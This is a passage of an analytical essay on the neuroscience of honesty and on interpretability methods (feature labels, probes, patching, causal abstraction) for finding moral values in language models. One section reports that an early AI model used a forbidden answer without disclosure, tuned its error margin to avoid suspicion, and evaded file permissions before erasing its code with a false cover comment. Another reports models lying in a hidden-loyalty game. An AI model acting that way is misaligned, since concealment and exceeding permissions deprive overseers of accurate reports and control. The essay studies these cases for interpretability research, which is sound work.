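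It is even weaker evidence of why these people were honest. Several of them said afterwards that they had acted for moral reasons, but Greene and Paxton decline to make any claim about their subjects' motives. The researchers do argue against fear of being caught, because they would expect it to produce extra activity whenever cheating was possible. But a subject who had decided at the outset that cheating wasn't worth the risk could have stayed calm for the rest of the session. Comparing activity by region may also miss differences between motives. Hein's team found no difference in regional activity between their two groups, although the modelled connections differed.

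### Control that works both ways

Later experiments did not settle the choice between Will and Grace. Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, had people memorise strings of letters while reporting private die rolls. The load reduced lying in two of three experiments, which suggests that lying takes more effort than honesty. But Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, found that honest people took longer than dishonest ones when it was unclear which answer was true.

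Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2020), in *Cognitive control increases honesty in cheaters but cheating in those who are honest*, proposed that both hypotheses are right, but about different people. They showed 40 subjects pairs of pictures, told them that each pair contained three differences, and paid them for reporting that they had found all three, without requiring them to point the differences out. Some pairs contained only one or two, so the researchers could tell when someone cheated. On average, people cheated on about a quarter of their opportunities, though some cheated only once or twice and a few almost every time.

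More activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region linked to holding back a response, was associated with a lower chance of cheating in that round among people who cheated often, but a higher chance among people who were usually honest. Speer and colleagues conclude that cognitive control overrides a person's default, whether that default is honesty or cheating. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty*, a commentary on the experiment, similarly describes the control network's role as flexible.

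The researchers tested the idea by fitting a model to 70% of the rounds and using activity in two control regions to predict cheating in the rest. Given a random cheated round and a random honest one, the model would rate the cheated round as more likely to involve cheating 76% of the time. Part of that accuracy may come from differences in how often each person cheated, because the model included a separate starting level for each person and was tested on the same people.

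If Speer and colleagues are right, activity in this region does not by itself favour honesty or cheating. To interpret a rise in activity, a researcher has to know what the person would otherwise have done.

### Reverse inference

In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned about a common way of interpreting brain scans. A researcher sees activity in a region, recalls that earlier studies found the same region active during self-control, and concludes that the subjects were exercising self-control. This is called *reverse inference* because it runs from brain activity back to a mental process. The inference is weak because most regions are active during many processes.

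Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Suppose that a region is active in 80% of tasks that require self-control and in 40% of tasks that do not. These numbers are invented. If a researcher starts out thinking that self-control is as likely as not, then after seeing the activity she should estimate its probability as

$$P(\text{control} \mid \text{active}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

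That is only modestly higher than 50%. If the region were active in only 5% of the other tasks, the probability would be 94%. The inference's strength therefore depends heavily on how often the region is active for other reasons, which a study of self-control alone can't show.

Greene and Paxton say their main result avoids this problem because there was no activity to interpret. But inferring a lack of self-control from a lack of activity requires the same kind of calculation. With the invented numbers, the region is inactive in 20% of tasks that involve self-control and 60% of tasks that don't. Finding it inactive would reduce the probability of self-control only from 50% to 25%.

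The experiment by Speer and colleagues shows how hard the problem is in practice. Honest subjects had more activity than cheaters in a brain network, which the researchers interpreted as thinking about oneself, and they concluded that honest people wanted to preserve a good self-image. The network overlapped with a map compiled from many earlier studies of such thinking, but the researchers acknowledge that it is also often active when people think about other minds or imagine the past and future. They consider these explanations unlikely because the task had no identifiable victim and gave people little reason to reminisce. They may well be right, but this argument is based on the design of the task rather than on the brain scans.

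Reading a motive from a scan requires a further inference. Even if a researcher knew that someone had exercised self-control, that person might have done so out of honesty or fear of getting caught.

### Changing the brain

Scans also cannot show whether a region's activity contributes to a decision or merely accompanies it. Alain Cohn gave this as a reason for stimulating the brain directly, in an interview about an experiment he had helped run (Dolan, 2017, *Non-invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior*).

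Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017, *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*) let 145 people report their own die rolls for money. Each person rolled ten times, and honest reports would have won about half the time. The researchers passed a weak current through the scalp to make cells in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in controlling behavior, more excitable. Cheating fell sharply compared with a control condition. In a second experiment with 156 people, stimulation reduced cheating that benefited the participants themselves but not cheating that benefited someone else.

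Other evidence comes from people with brain damage. Jenkins, Zhu and Hsu (2016), in *Cognitive neuroscience of honesty and deception*, describe a 2014 experiment, led by Zhu, in which people could earn more by sending another player a deceptive message. People with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex were more willing to send one. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that honesty requires cognitive control when lying pays.

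Both findings partly pass the test of use, since changing the region changed what people did. But they do not identify a motive, because stimulation could either make honesty a stronger motive or help people act on a motive they already had. The University of Zurich's *Brain stimulation influences honest behavior* reports that about 8% of participants cheated at every opportunity and that stimulation did not change that number. This fits the second explanation better, since at least some of these participants might have cheated less if stimulation had created a desire to be honest. Maréchal and colleagues found no change in moral beliefs or in material self-interest, and they think the stimulated process resolves conflicts between honesty and self-interest.

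*Role of the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations* cites earlier work in which inhibiting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made people more generous when dividing money with a stranger, so the region does not always promote good behaviour. In *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy*, stimulating a different region reduced dishonesty only when others would discover it, as one would expect if the stimulation affected people's concern for their image.

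### From brains to networks

Many of the practical limits on these experiments disappear in a neural network. Hein's team had to compare different people, because a person who has had one history can't go back and have the other. A researcher can restart the same model from the same state as often as she likes and change one sentence of its history. She can also run thousands of cases, so she need not draw conclusions from four extra correct answers. She can add a steering vector of known size and leave it out of the next run, whereas a current through the scalp affects a broad patch of tissue by an uncertain amount, and a lesion is permanent. She can also read every weight, so she doesn't have to estimate the connections as dynamic causal modelling does.

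Neuroscientists who see activity in the ventral striatum can draw on decades of research linking that region to reward. That research supports only weak inferences, as Poldrack warned, but interpretability researchers have no established equivalent for neural networks. Different people's brains also have their parts in roughly the same places, which is why Hein's classifier could learn from some people and be tested on another. Two networks that start from different random weights can represent the same thing along different directions, so a classifier trained on one will not generally work on the other unless those directions are matched up first.

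The methods used to induce motives in people may not work on neural networks. Hein's team had independent grounds for thinking that watching someone in pain arouses empathy in people. A description of someone in pain might arouse something similar in a language model, or might only make compassionate phrases more likely. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by training a known motive into a model.

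Reverse inference is easier to deal with in neural networks than in brains, at least for simple properties. A researcher can run the model on a million texts and count how often a state is active for other reasons. This works for a property she can check in each text, such as whether it mentions money. Checking whether honesty motivated the model runs into the difficulty that Chalmers raised about training probes for goals.

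## What a moral label on an internal feature shows

A researcher has to choose an internal state before she can count how often it is active. Sparse autoencoders supply huge numbers of candidates, and automated systems attach a short description, or label, to each one. A label such as "deception and betrayal" seems to describe what the feature represents, so it could serve as evidence for the content test, but its reliability depends on where the feature and the label came from.

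A sparse autoencoder works in two steps, which *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets out in essentially this form:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns the model's activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $a$, which gives the strength of each feature. The function $\sigma$ usually replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features are off at any moment. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to the features' strengths to produce $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the original vector. Because training penalises activity as well as reconstruction error, the autoencoder learns to represent each vector with only a few features.

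This procedure does not refer to meaning or to what the model writes next. It produces numbered features, and someone still has to work out what they respond to. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a stronger penalty can make features look cleaner while losing information needed to explain what the model does.

### Writing and scoring a label

An autoencoder can have millions of features, too many to read by hand. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes the standard automated procedure for describing them. Researchers collect texts that activate a feature, usually the ones that activate it most, and ask a language model to describe what the texts have in common. They then give the description to another model and score it by how well that model predicts which new texts activate the feature.

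*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a feature that was strongly active (27.84) on "statement" in a sentence about a politician who "said in a statement", and weakly active (3.48) on "Speaking" in a sentence about a BBC broadcast. The labelling model called it "structural elements in discourse" and added speech attribution, prepositional phrases and formal markers. Most people would probably say the feature has to do with quoting someone. The vaguer label still scored 0.84 for detecting which texts activate the feature, and 0.76 on a test of whether the right words in them were highlighted.

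Such tests usually use equal numbers of active and inactive texts, which makes labels look more informative than they are. Suppose a model using a label classifies 84% of each kind correctly, and the feature is active in one text out of a thousand. In a million texts, the model would pick out 840 of the 1,000 active ones, but also about 160,000 inactive ones. Only about one in 190 of the texts that seemed to fit the label would activate the feature.

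Researchers have not settled on a better score. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) found that different papers often use different ones without a theoretical justification.

### Where the reader's expectations come in

A labelling model that is shown only the strongest examples may miss most of what a feature does. For example, a feature might be most active on confessions of fraud and weakly active on any apology, but the label would mention only fraud. The model will also probably choose a familiar word such as "dishonesty" over an awkward but accurate phrase about people correcting earlier statements. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes explanations in ordinary language as especially prone to false positives, because many plausible stories fit the same behaviour.

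The salmon in that title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent brain activity, because they had tested thousands of small regions without correcting for the number of tests. Searching for moral features carries the same risk. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of someone searching 32,000 candidates for features related to sentiment, and warns that most of the hundreds she finds may be false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, about 1,600 features would pass by chance even if none were related to sentiment.

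An accurate label can also mislead. A feature that is active on crime novels, fraud trials and dictionary entries for "lie" will probably be labeled "deception", though most of those texts are not deceptive. The label describes what the text is about, but readers can easily mistake it for a description of what the model is doing.

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained about "wishful mnemonics", intuitive names that programmers gave to parts of their programs without evidence that the names applied. Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics* lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as examples. Feature labels are better supported than those names, because the labelling model starts from evidence about when a feature is active. But that evidence doesn't show that the feature does what its label suggests.

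### An audit of 54 moral prompts

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) examined which neurons are active in a small open model as it answers moral questions. Of their 54 prompts, 31 were variants of the trolley problem, in which five people will die unless someone diverts a runaway trolley towards one person. The others were classic dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics itself and role-playing scenarios. The Transluce platform had labelled the neurons by a procedure like the one above. The researchers counted a neuron as ethics-related if its label contained a word from a fixed list, such as "moral", "honesty" or "harm", but excluded 88 neurons whose labels used the word in an unrelated sense.

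Dasdan and colleagues distinguish four things that an audit could measure: how common ethics labels are (prevalence), how high they rank among the active neurons (ranking), what the model recommends (behaviour), and which internal states cause that recommendation (causal contribution). They measured all but causal contribution.

In each group of prompts, an average of 5.1% to 5.7% of the listed neurons had ethics labels. It is hard to know whether that is a lot, because the researchers ran no comparable prompts without moral content, such as recipes, which might also give about 5%.

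The ranking varied more. Transluce ranks each neuron by how active it is relative to its own usual extremes. The highest-ranked ethics label typically came third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. Ethics labels were about four times as common in the top ten of the trolley lists as in the full lists. But much of this depends on one neuron, whose label mentions ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism. When Dasdan and colleagues reclassified it as unrelated to ethics, the typical position in the trolley prompts fell to sixth or seventh, and the fourfold difference shrank to about twofold. The position also changed between two prompts that differed only in spacing, from fourth to second.

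Moral words in the prompt did not reliably make ethics labels rank higher. When the prompt asked for a ranking of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, the highest ethics label came 78th. The researchers conjecture that a concrete choice about harming identifiable people matters more than moral words. They also give a counterexample, an abstract question about America's role in the world, where an ethics label came second. The lists combine activity from the prompt and the model's answer, so a high-ranking ethics label may only reflect moral words in the answer.

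The model recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 variants, recommended leaving it alone in one, and made no definite recommendation in 11. Dasdan and colleagues collected these answers in a separate run from the neuron data, so they could not check whether a higher-ranking ethics label was associated with a particular verdict.

Ethics could play a large part in the model's answers despite the 5% figure. A good decision about a medical dilemma depends on the patient's chances, the law and the number of people affected, and neurons that represent these things will have medical, legal or numerical labels. Similarly, a model that warned a user about a risky pension because it cared about them would need to represent the savings, the risk and the user's age, and none of those labels would contain a word from the list. A small group of neurons can also have a large effect, and a highly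 ranked neuron may have no effect.

For this reason, Dasdan and colleagues propose a criterion that does not depend on labels. A model is *mechanistically aligned* on a class of moral problems if the features that carry ethically relevant information cause its moral conclusions, and still do so when the surface wording changes. This criterion includes the tests of content and use and part of the test of generality, but not the test of discrimination. A model that sought its graders' approval could therefore meet it on every problem where the graders favor the morally correct conclusion.

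### Deception labels when a model deceives

If a feature labelled "deception" represents the model's own deception, it should be active when the model deceives someone. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game of hidden loyalties. The model plays a secret faction leader who wins if elected president, and the other players ask it directly which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once.

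In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies examined. Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In a Llama model, turning deception features up or down did not stop the lying, although a similar change to a feature for bananas could keep the model from mentioning bananas.

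The experiment is small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model, and the researchers prompted the model to play ruthlessly to win. Bluffing in a game is different from betraying someone, so a feature for betrayal could reasonably stay inactive. But the instructions discuss deception at length, so one would expect a feature for deception to activate at least on them. Unless the researchers looked only at what the model said, the inactivity is evidence against the labels even as descriptions of a topic.

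The result might also come from *feature absorption*, a known fault of autoencoders in which a general feature stays off in cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a model could have a general deception feature that stays off during games because a feature for bluffing in games activates instead. The deception label would then be accurate for most texts but not for the lies being tested.

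Autoencoder features can contain information about deception even when the features labeled as related to deception are inactive. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception classifiers trained on a Gemma model's original activations with ones trained on its autoencoder features. The classifiers trained on features generally did about as well or slightly worse. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) searched, without using labels, for the features whose activity differed most between instructions to answer truthfully and instructions to deceive. It found a few that were strongly active under one instruction and nearly inactive under the other. These features may track the instruction to lie rather than the lying itself, since the two always occurred together.

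Anthropic reports cases in which labelled features matched the model's conduct. In one, an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview was told not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran an overly broad search and accidentally saw the answer. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and widened its stated margin of error to look "tight but not implausibly tight". No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search. Features associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active while it chose the margin.

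The accidental search makes this more convincing than a single active feature would be, because it provides a comparison within the same episode. Still, the model was reasoning openly about how not to look suspicious, and a feature that merely tracks text on that subject would also have been active. Anthropic's other case is harder to explain this way. The model wrote code that got around its file permissions and then erased itself, with a comment giving an innocent reason for the erasure. Features for manipulation and concealment were still active, but the model had earlier called its plan "sneaky", and the features could have been responding to that.

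The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* concludes from such activity that these early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive". The features support only the weaker claim that the model represented concealment while it was concealing something. They don't establish whether that representation influenced what the model did. Anthropic also examined only two such cover-ups, and chose both because the conduct was already suspicious.

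### Labels as hypotheses

Labels are still useful. A researcher searching a million features for one that represents honesty can use the labels to quickly guess which ones to test. McDermott's complaint applies when she treats the guess as a finding.

Testing a label well starts with choosing good examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) showed the labelling model up to ten of the strongest examples for each feature and five from each quarter of its range, so weak activations also shaped the description. The test then included random texts where the feature was inactive, and near misses, where the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. Two language models from different developers tested each other's labels, which makes it less likely that a label scores well only because the same model wrote and judged it.

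For a feature labelled "deception", the most useful near misses would separate the subject of a text from the model's conduct:

| What the model writes | If the feature tracks the subject | If it tracks the model's own deception |
|---|---|---|
| A true account of a fraud trial | Active | Inactive |
| A false account of a fraud trial, meant to mislead | Active | Active |
| A true weather report | Inactive | Inactive |
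| A false weather report, meant to mislead | Inactive | Active |

The true account of the trial and the false weather report provide most of the evidence here. An honest mistake about the weather would be a useful additional control, because a feature that tracks falsehood would be active on it and one that tracks deception would not.

Even a label that passes all these checks describes only when the feature is active. *SharedSAE* (2026) therefore scores separately whether a description picks out its feature and whether changing the feature affects the behaviour described. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about a newer method, in which one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. A successful reconstruction shows that the description contains enough information to identify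 the state, but a researcher has to change the state to find out what it does.

Anthropic studied a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" in a case where Claude Mythos Preview tended to search for login credentials it was not supposed to use. Weakening the feature made these searches less frequent, as the label would suggest, because the model no longer considered searching. Moderately strengthening the feature also made them less frequent, because the model more often recognised the task as unsafe and refused.

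## When a represented value drives the decision

Adjusting the feature for risky code changed how often Claude Mythos Preview searched for login credentials. This shows that the feature can affect the model's behaviour, but not how much it contributes when no one adjusts it. The searches may normally have a different cause.

A researcher who claims that a model uses a value may have decoded the value from the activations, changed the representation and seen the output change, or shown that the model's ordinary behaviour depends on the representation. The test of use requires at least the second finding, and the third is much better evidence. The test of role also requires the representation to affect what the model chooses, not only how it phrases the choice.

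### Decoding, removing and copying

A linear probe decodes a property from an activation vector $x$ by computing

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated probability that the property is present, for example that the user's plan is risky. Training on labelled examples sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$.

If $d$ is a unit vector along a direction, ablating that direction changes the activation to

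$$x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$$

so that $x' \cdot d = 0$. Zero may be an unusual value for the model, in which case the damage could come from the oddity of the input to later layers. Researchers can instead set the component along $d$ to its average value $m$, by computing $x' = x - (x \cdot d - m)\,d$.

*Mediation analysis* measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Statisticians use it to ask, for example, how far a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. In a network, the cause is a change of input and the intermediate step is a representation $M$. Let $Y(r)$ be the probability of a warning when the user describes a risky plan and $Y(s)$ the probability when the plan is safe. The total effect of the risk, and the indirect effect through $M$, are

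$$TE = Y(r) - Y(s), \qquad IE = Y\big(s,\ M \leftarrow M(r)\big) - Y(s)$$

The second formula describes activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the safe plan but gives $M$ the value it had for the risky plan. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) defines the effect of patching in these terms.

Suppose that a model warns a user about their retirement savings with probability 0.9 if the plan is risky and 0.1 if it is safe. The total effect is 0.8. Copying the risk representation into the safe run raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6, so the indirect effect is 0.5, or 62.5% of the total. (These numbers are invented, and the share depends on the scale. In log odds, which many patching experiments use, it is 59%.)

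This result concerns *sufficiency*, since the risk representation alone produced most of the difference in an otherwise safe conversation. To test *necessity*, the researcher copies the safe representation into the risky run. If the probability of a warning then falls only from 0.9 to 0.7, the representation contributed 0.5 when she added it but only 0.2 when she removed it. The two results can differ because the risky conversation may contain other grounds for a warning, such as the fact that the tip came from a coworker. Each ground is sufficient but not necessary if either one produces a warning, and necessary but not sufficient if a warning requires both. A researcher who runs only one of these experiments and reports that the representation "drives" the warning has left either sufficiency or necessity untested.

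Even if both experiments gave the full 0.8, they would not show that the model cares about the risk for the user's sake. Davidson analyzes a reason for acting as a want plus a belief, and the risk representation supplies at most the belief. The model might want the user to be safe, the user to know the truth, or a grader to approve, and with any of these wants, believing the plan is risky would lead it to warn the user. A model that had only learned what sensible friends write would also need to represent the risk. Only the plan changed between the two runs, so the want is probably the same in both, and patching between them would not reveal it.

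A researcher could test the motive further by keeping the risk and changing what is at stake. They could describe the same cryptocurrency purchase as part of a classroom exercise with play money, and copy the risk representation into that conversation. If it increased the model's tendency to tell the user to sell just as much, concern for the user's welfare would be a poor explanation of the link. If the effect disappeared, a crude script would be less likely, but approval-seeking could still explain the result, because the model might have learned that graders dislike solemn warnings about play money.

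### Moving answers to a moral questionnaire

Moral foundations theory holds that human moral judgement draws on at least five distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for these concerns in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They assembled about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each concern, such as a teenager laughing at a stranger who fumbles with their groceries, and about 200 more on ordinary social norms. For each concern, they averaged the activations at the last token of its scenarios, subtracted the average for a contrasting set, and scaled the result to length one.

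The resulting directions generalised to a different kind of text. The researchers ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and measured how far each post's activation lay along each direction. In Llama, posts about care stood out most clearly. Fairness was much weaker, and in some layers the posts labelled as fairness scored lower than the others. In Qwen, the directions separated all five concerns. This is good evidence that the concerns can be decoded, except for fairness in Llama.

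The researchers then steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about moral opinions on a scale from 1 to 5. They scored each item as the average of the five answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, so a score could rise without changing the model's most likely answer. The table shows the change in Llama's score per unit of steering, for strengths from −2 to 2.

| Concern | Steering along the whole direction | Steering with ten autoencoder features |
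|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 | 0.523 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 | 0.301 |
| Authority | 0.041 | 0.234 |

Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive steering along the care direction raised the care score by about one point, while the same change for authority raised its score by less than a fifth of a point. Yu and colleagues suspect that training a model to be obedient and helpful ties authority and loyalty to its representation of normal conduct, so subtracting the social-norm scenarios removes much of the signal for those two values. They note that testing this would require comparing the models with versions that had not had this training. The two columns are also hard to compare because the feature method set the features to a multiple of their highest recorded activity, and one unit on that scale may be a much larger change. In Qwen, steering along the whole direction generally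 worked better than the feature method.

As a control, the researchers gave the steered models 2,000 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Llama's accuracy stayed between 63.7% and 65.3% with whole directions and between 61.0% and 65.3% with features, so the steering had not simply broken the model. This control can't show that the effect is specific to care. To test that, it would help to measure how a random direction of the same length changes the care score, and how the care direction changes the scores for the other four concerns. The reported effects are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers reported each concern at the layer where steering raised its score most steeply.

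The steering changed the model's questionnaire ratings, which fall somewhere between wording and choice. A higher rating expresses a different opinion about what matters, which is more than a change of tone, but the model can give that rating without helping anyone or giving anything up. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that found a gap between the principles models endorse and their judgements of concrete cases.

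They conclude that the models are doing more than mimicking moral language, because the concerns have a stable structure inside the network and affect its answers. The experiment supports those two premises better than it supports the conclusion. A good mimic would also need to represent care separately from authority in order to write a nurse differently from a sergeant, and steering that representation would change its questionnaire answers too. Steering also doesn't show that the models' ordinary answers depend on these directions. Subtracting a multiple of the care direction can push the activation well past the point where care is absent, so it doesn't test what happens when care is only removed.

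### Moving an allocation of money

In the Dictator Game, a standard experiment in economics, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct divide $100 and reply with a single whole number. Because the reply contained no other text, an intervention could change only the amount, not the tone.

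With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average. When the researchers added one word to the prompt, the model gave 49.1% as a "generous" decision maker and 22.1% as a "selfish" one. People give about 28% on average, according to an earlier review that the researchers cite.

The researchers compared the activations under the two words and selected the 2,048 autoencoder features, out of more than eight million, that best matched the difference. To reduce the influence of any one wording, they considered only features that pointed the same way in nine pairs of prompts, which varied the sum, the adjectives and the description of the task. They then found that 328 of the selected features were relatively more active on benchmarks that need several steps of reasoning, 327 were relatively more active on benchmarks that call for quick judgements about sentiment, stereotypes or common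 misconceptions, and 1,393 fell into neither group.

Patching the reasoning-related features had the largest effect. When the researchers ran the generous prompt but gave these features the values they had under the selfish prompt, giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Patching the quick-judgement features reduced it by 1.0 point, and patching an equal number of randomly chosen features from the unsorted group reduced it by 0.6. The gap between the two prompts was 27 points, so the reasoning-related features accounted for about 38% of it. Patching values from the generous prompt into the selfish one increased giving in a similar pattern.

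The random features are a useful control because they show that patching about 300 features does not in itself change the allocation. However, if they differed less between the two prompts than the other features did, patching them was a smaller intervention, even though the number of features was the same.

Zhang and colleagues also combined the differences into a steering vector and added it under the neutral prompt, which doesn't specify what kind of person the model should be. Positive steering moved the allocation towards an equal split, and negative steering towards zero. The vector also worked in other games. In the Trust Game, a player sends money that is tripled before it reaches the recipient, who may return some of it. The amount sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with positive steering and fell to 2.8% with negative steering. The vector had almost no effect on three arithmetic puzzles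 that also required a whole number.

This experiment changed a choice, though a hypothetical one, and on the test of role it is stronger than the questionnaire study. It is less clear what the features represent. The researchers looked at which words each feature makes more likely. For example, one feature in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0", and one in layer 23 promotes "split" and "50". Features like these may be part of the answer the model is forming. If so, changing them would alter the amount without revealing why the model chose it. The arithmetic puzzles are evidence against the vector pushing every numerical answer towards 50 or 0, but it could still push every division of money towards half.

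The other games offer some ways to check whether the vector promotes equal outcomes or just a habit of halving. In one version of the Dictator Game, the recipient gets only a quarter of what the model sends, so the model must send $80 for an equal outcome. In another, the recipient gets four times what the model sends, so it must send only $20. A vector that promotes equal outcomes should push the amounts towards $80 and $20, whereas a habit of halving would push both towards $50. The researchers report that positive steering raised the amounts, which by itself fits more than one explanation.

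The Ultimatum Game results fit the word "altruism" less well. In this game, a second player can reject the first player's offer, leaving both with nothing. Positive steering shifted the smallest offer the model would accept in much the same direction as the offers it made. Someone who wanted the other player to do well would have reason to accept less, whereas insisting on more fits a preference for equal shares or a tendency to name larger amounts.

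The experiment also began with an instruction, so the features carry the effect of the word "generous" or "selfish" from one run to the other. A model can follow such a word as an actor follows a stage direction. The steering results suggest that the same features can influence giving without the instruction, but they don't show that the ordinary 46.4% depends on them. Ablating the features under the neutral prompt and checking whether the model gave less would test this more directly. The features could pass every test described so far even if the model split money evenly because it had learned that this looks good or that people in such stories usually do it.

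### When the intervention creates the effect

Both studies assume that if changing a direction produces the expected behaviour, the model itself uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can go wrong, with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden numbers, and combines them into an output:

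$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The output does not depend on $h_1$. It would change if $h_2$ changed, but $h_2$ is always zero, so that pathway is dormant.

Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has used variation in $h_1$, which the network ignores, to switch on a pathway through $h_2$ that the network never uses, but it looks as if the researcher has found where the network stores its input.

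Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that one feed-forward block contributed little to this task. The researchers nevertheless trained a direction inside the block which, when patched, cut the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. Patching the whole block didn't weaken the preference at all. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights ignore, the effect fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream held up much better under the same check, going from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

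Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, argued that the check also rejects sound explanations. When they applied it to $h_3$, which everyone agrees carries the signal in the toy network, it removed 80% of the effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gave 1.8 instead of 5. They also considered the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because patching the suspicious direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they saw as a failure to find anything rather than an illusion. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

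The reply succeeds against the check as a general test, but it doesn't explain why part of a block should have a large effect when the whole block has none. That comparison doesn't rely on the check, and Tanyel and Ayvaz develop it into a general method. They prove that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the effects sum, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In one of their examples, a direction trained to change a model's verdict on movie reviews moved the answer three times as far as patching the whole final state did, so the rest of the state must have moved it back by about twice the effect of patching the whole state. They trace most of this excess to training that keeps rewarding a larger effect.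 When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

In the savings example, suppose that copying the entire state at the same layer and position had raised the probability of a warning to only 0.4. A trained direction that raised it to 0.6 would then have had a larger effect than the network's own state has there, and the researcher should not attribute the extra 0.2 to the network.

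The two moral studies are less exposed to this problem than the GPT-2 experiment, because their researchers chose directions and features by comparing activations rather than training them to produce the largest effect. But steering can still push activations to values the model never reaches by itself. Patching uses values the model computed, but it can pair a "selfish" value of one feature with a "generous" value of another, a combination no actual prompt would produce.

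### Backups that hide a cause

Ablation can also make a representation seem less important than it is. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others, which found that when researchers disable one component of a language model, later components that are normally inactive can take over its function. If removing the risk representation reduced the probability of a warning only from 0.9 to 0.85, the model might still rely heavily on that representation in ordinary runs, because a later component could have compensated for its removal. A researcher could test for this by holding the later components at their values from the ordinary run, or by ablating them as well.

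When a motive is removed, a rival motive may act as the backup. Suppose a model gives a warning out of honesty but would have given the same warning for approval if the honesty were absent. Removing the honesty would not change the answer, even though honesty was the reason for it. Similarly, Davidson's son could have telephoned his mother because he missed her, even if he would otherwise have called for the money. A failed necessity test is therefore weak evidence that a value played no part. It is much better evidence about how reliably the model gives the warning, and a user who wants the warning may be glad that the model has two ways of producing it.

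### Too many explanations that fit

Some researchers test a whole algorithm rather than patching single directions. In *causal abstraction*, a researcher writes a simple procedure, such as "work out whether the plan is risky, and warn if it is", then looks for a map from the network's activations to the procedure's variables. The map is good if swapping a variable in the procedure and swapping the matching activations in the network lead to the same output. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs match.

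How good the result is depends on how flexible the map may be. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can fit any procedure for a task to any network that performs the task. In their experiments on the task with the two names, flexible maps reached 100% accuracy even for language models with random weights, which could not perform the task. A researcher with such a map could probably find an "honesty procedure" in an untrained network.

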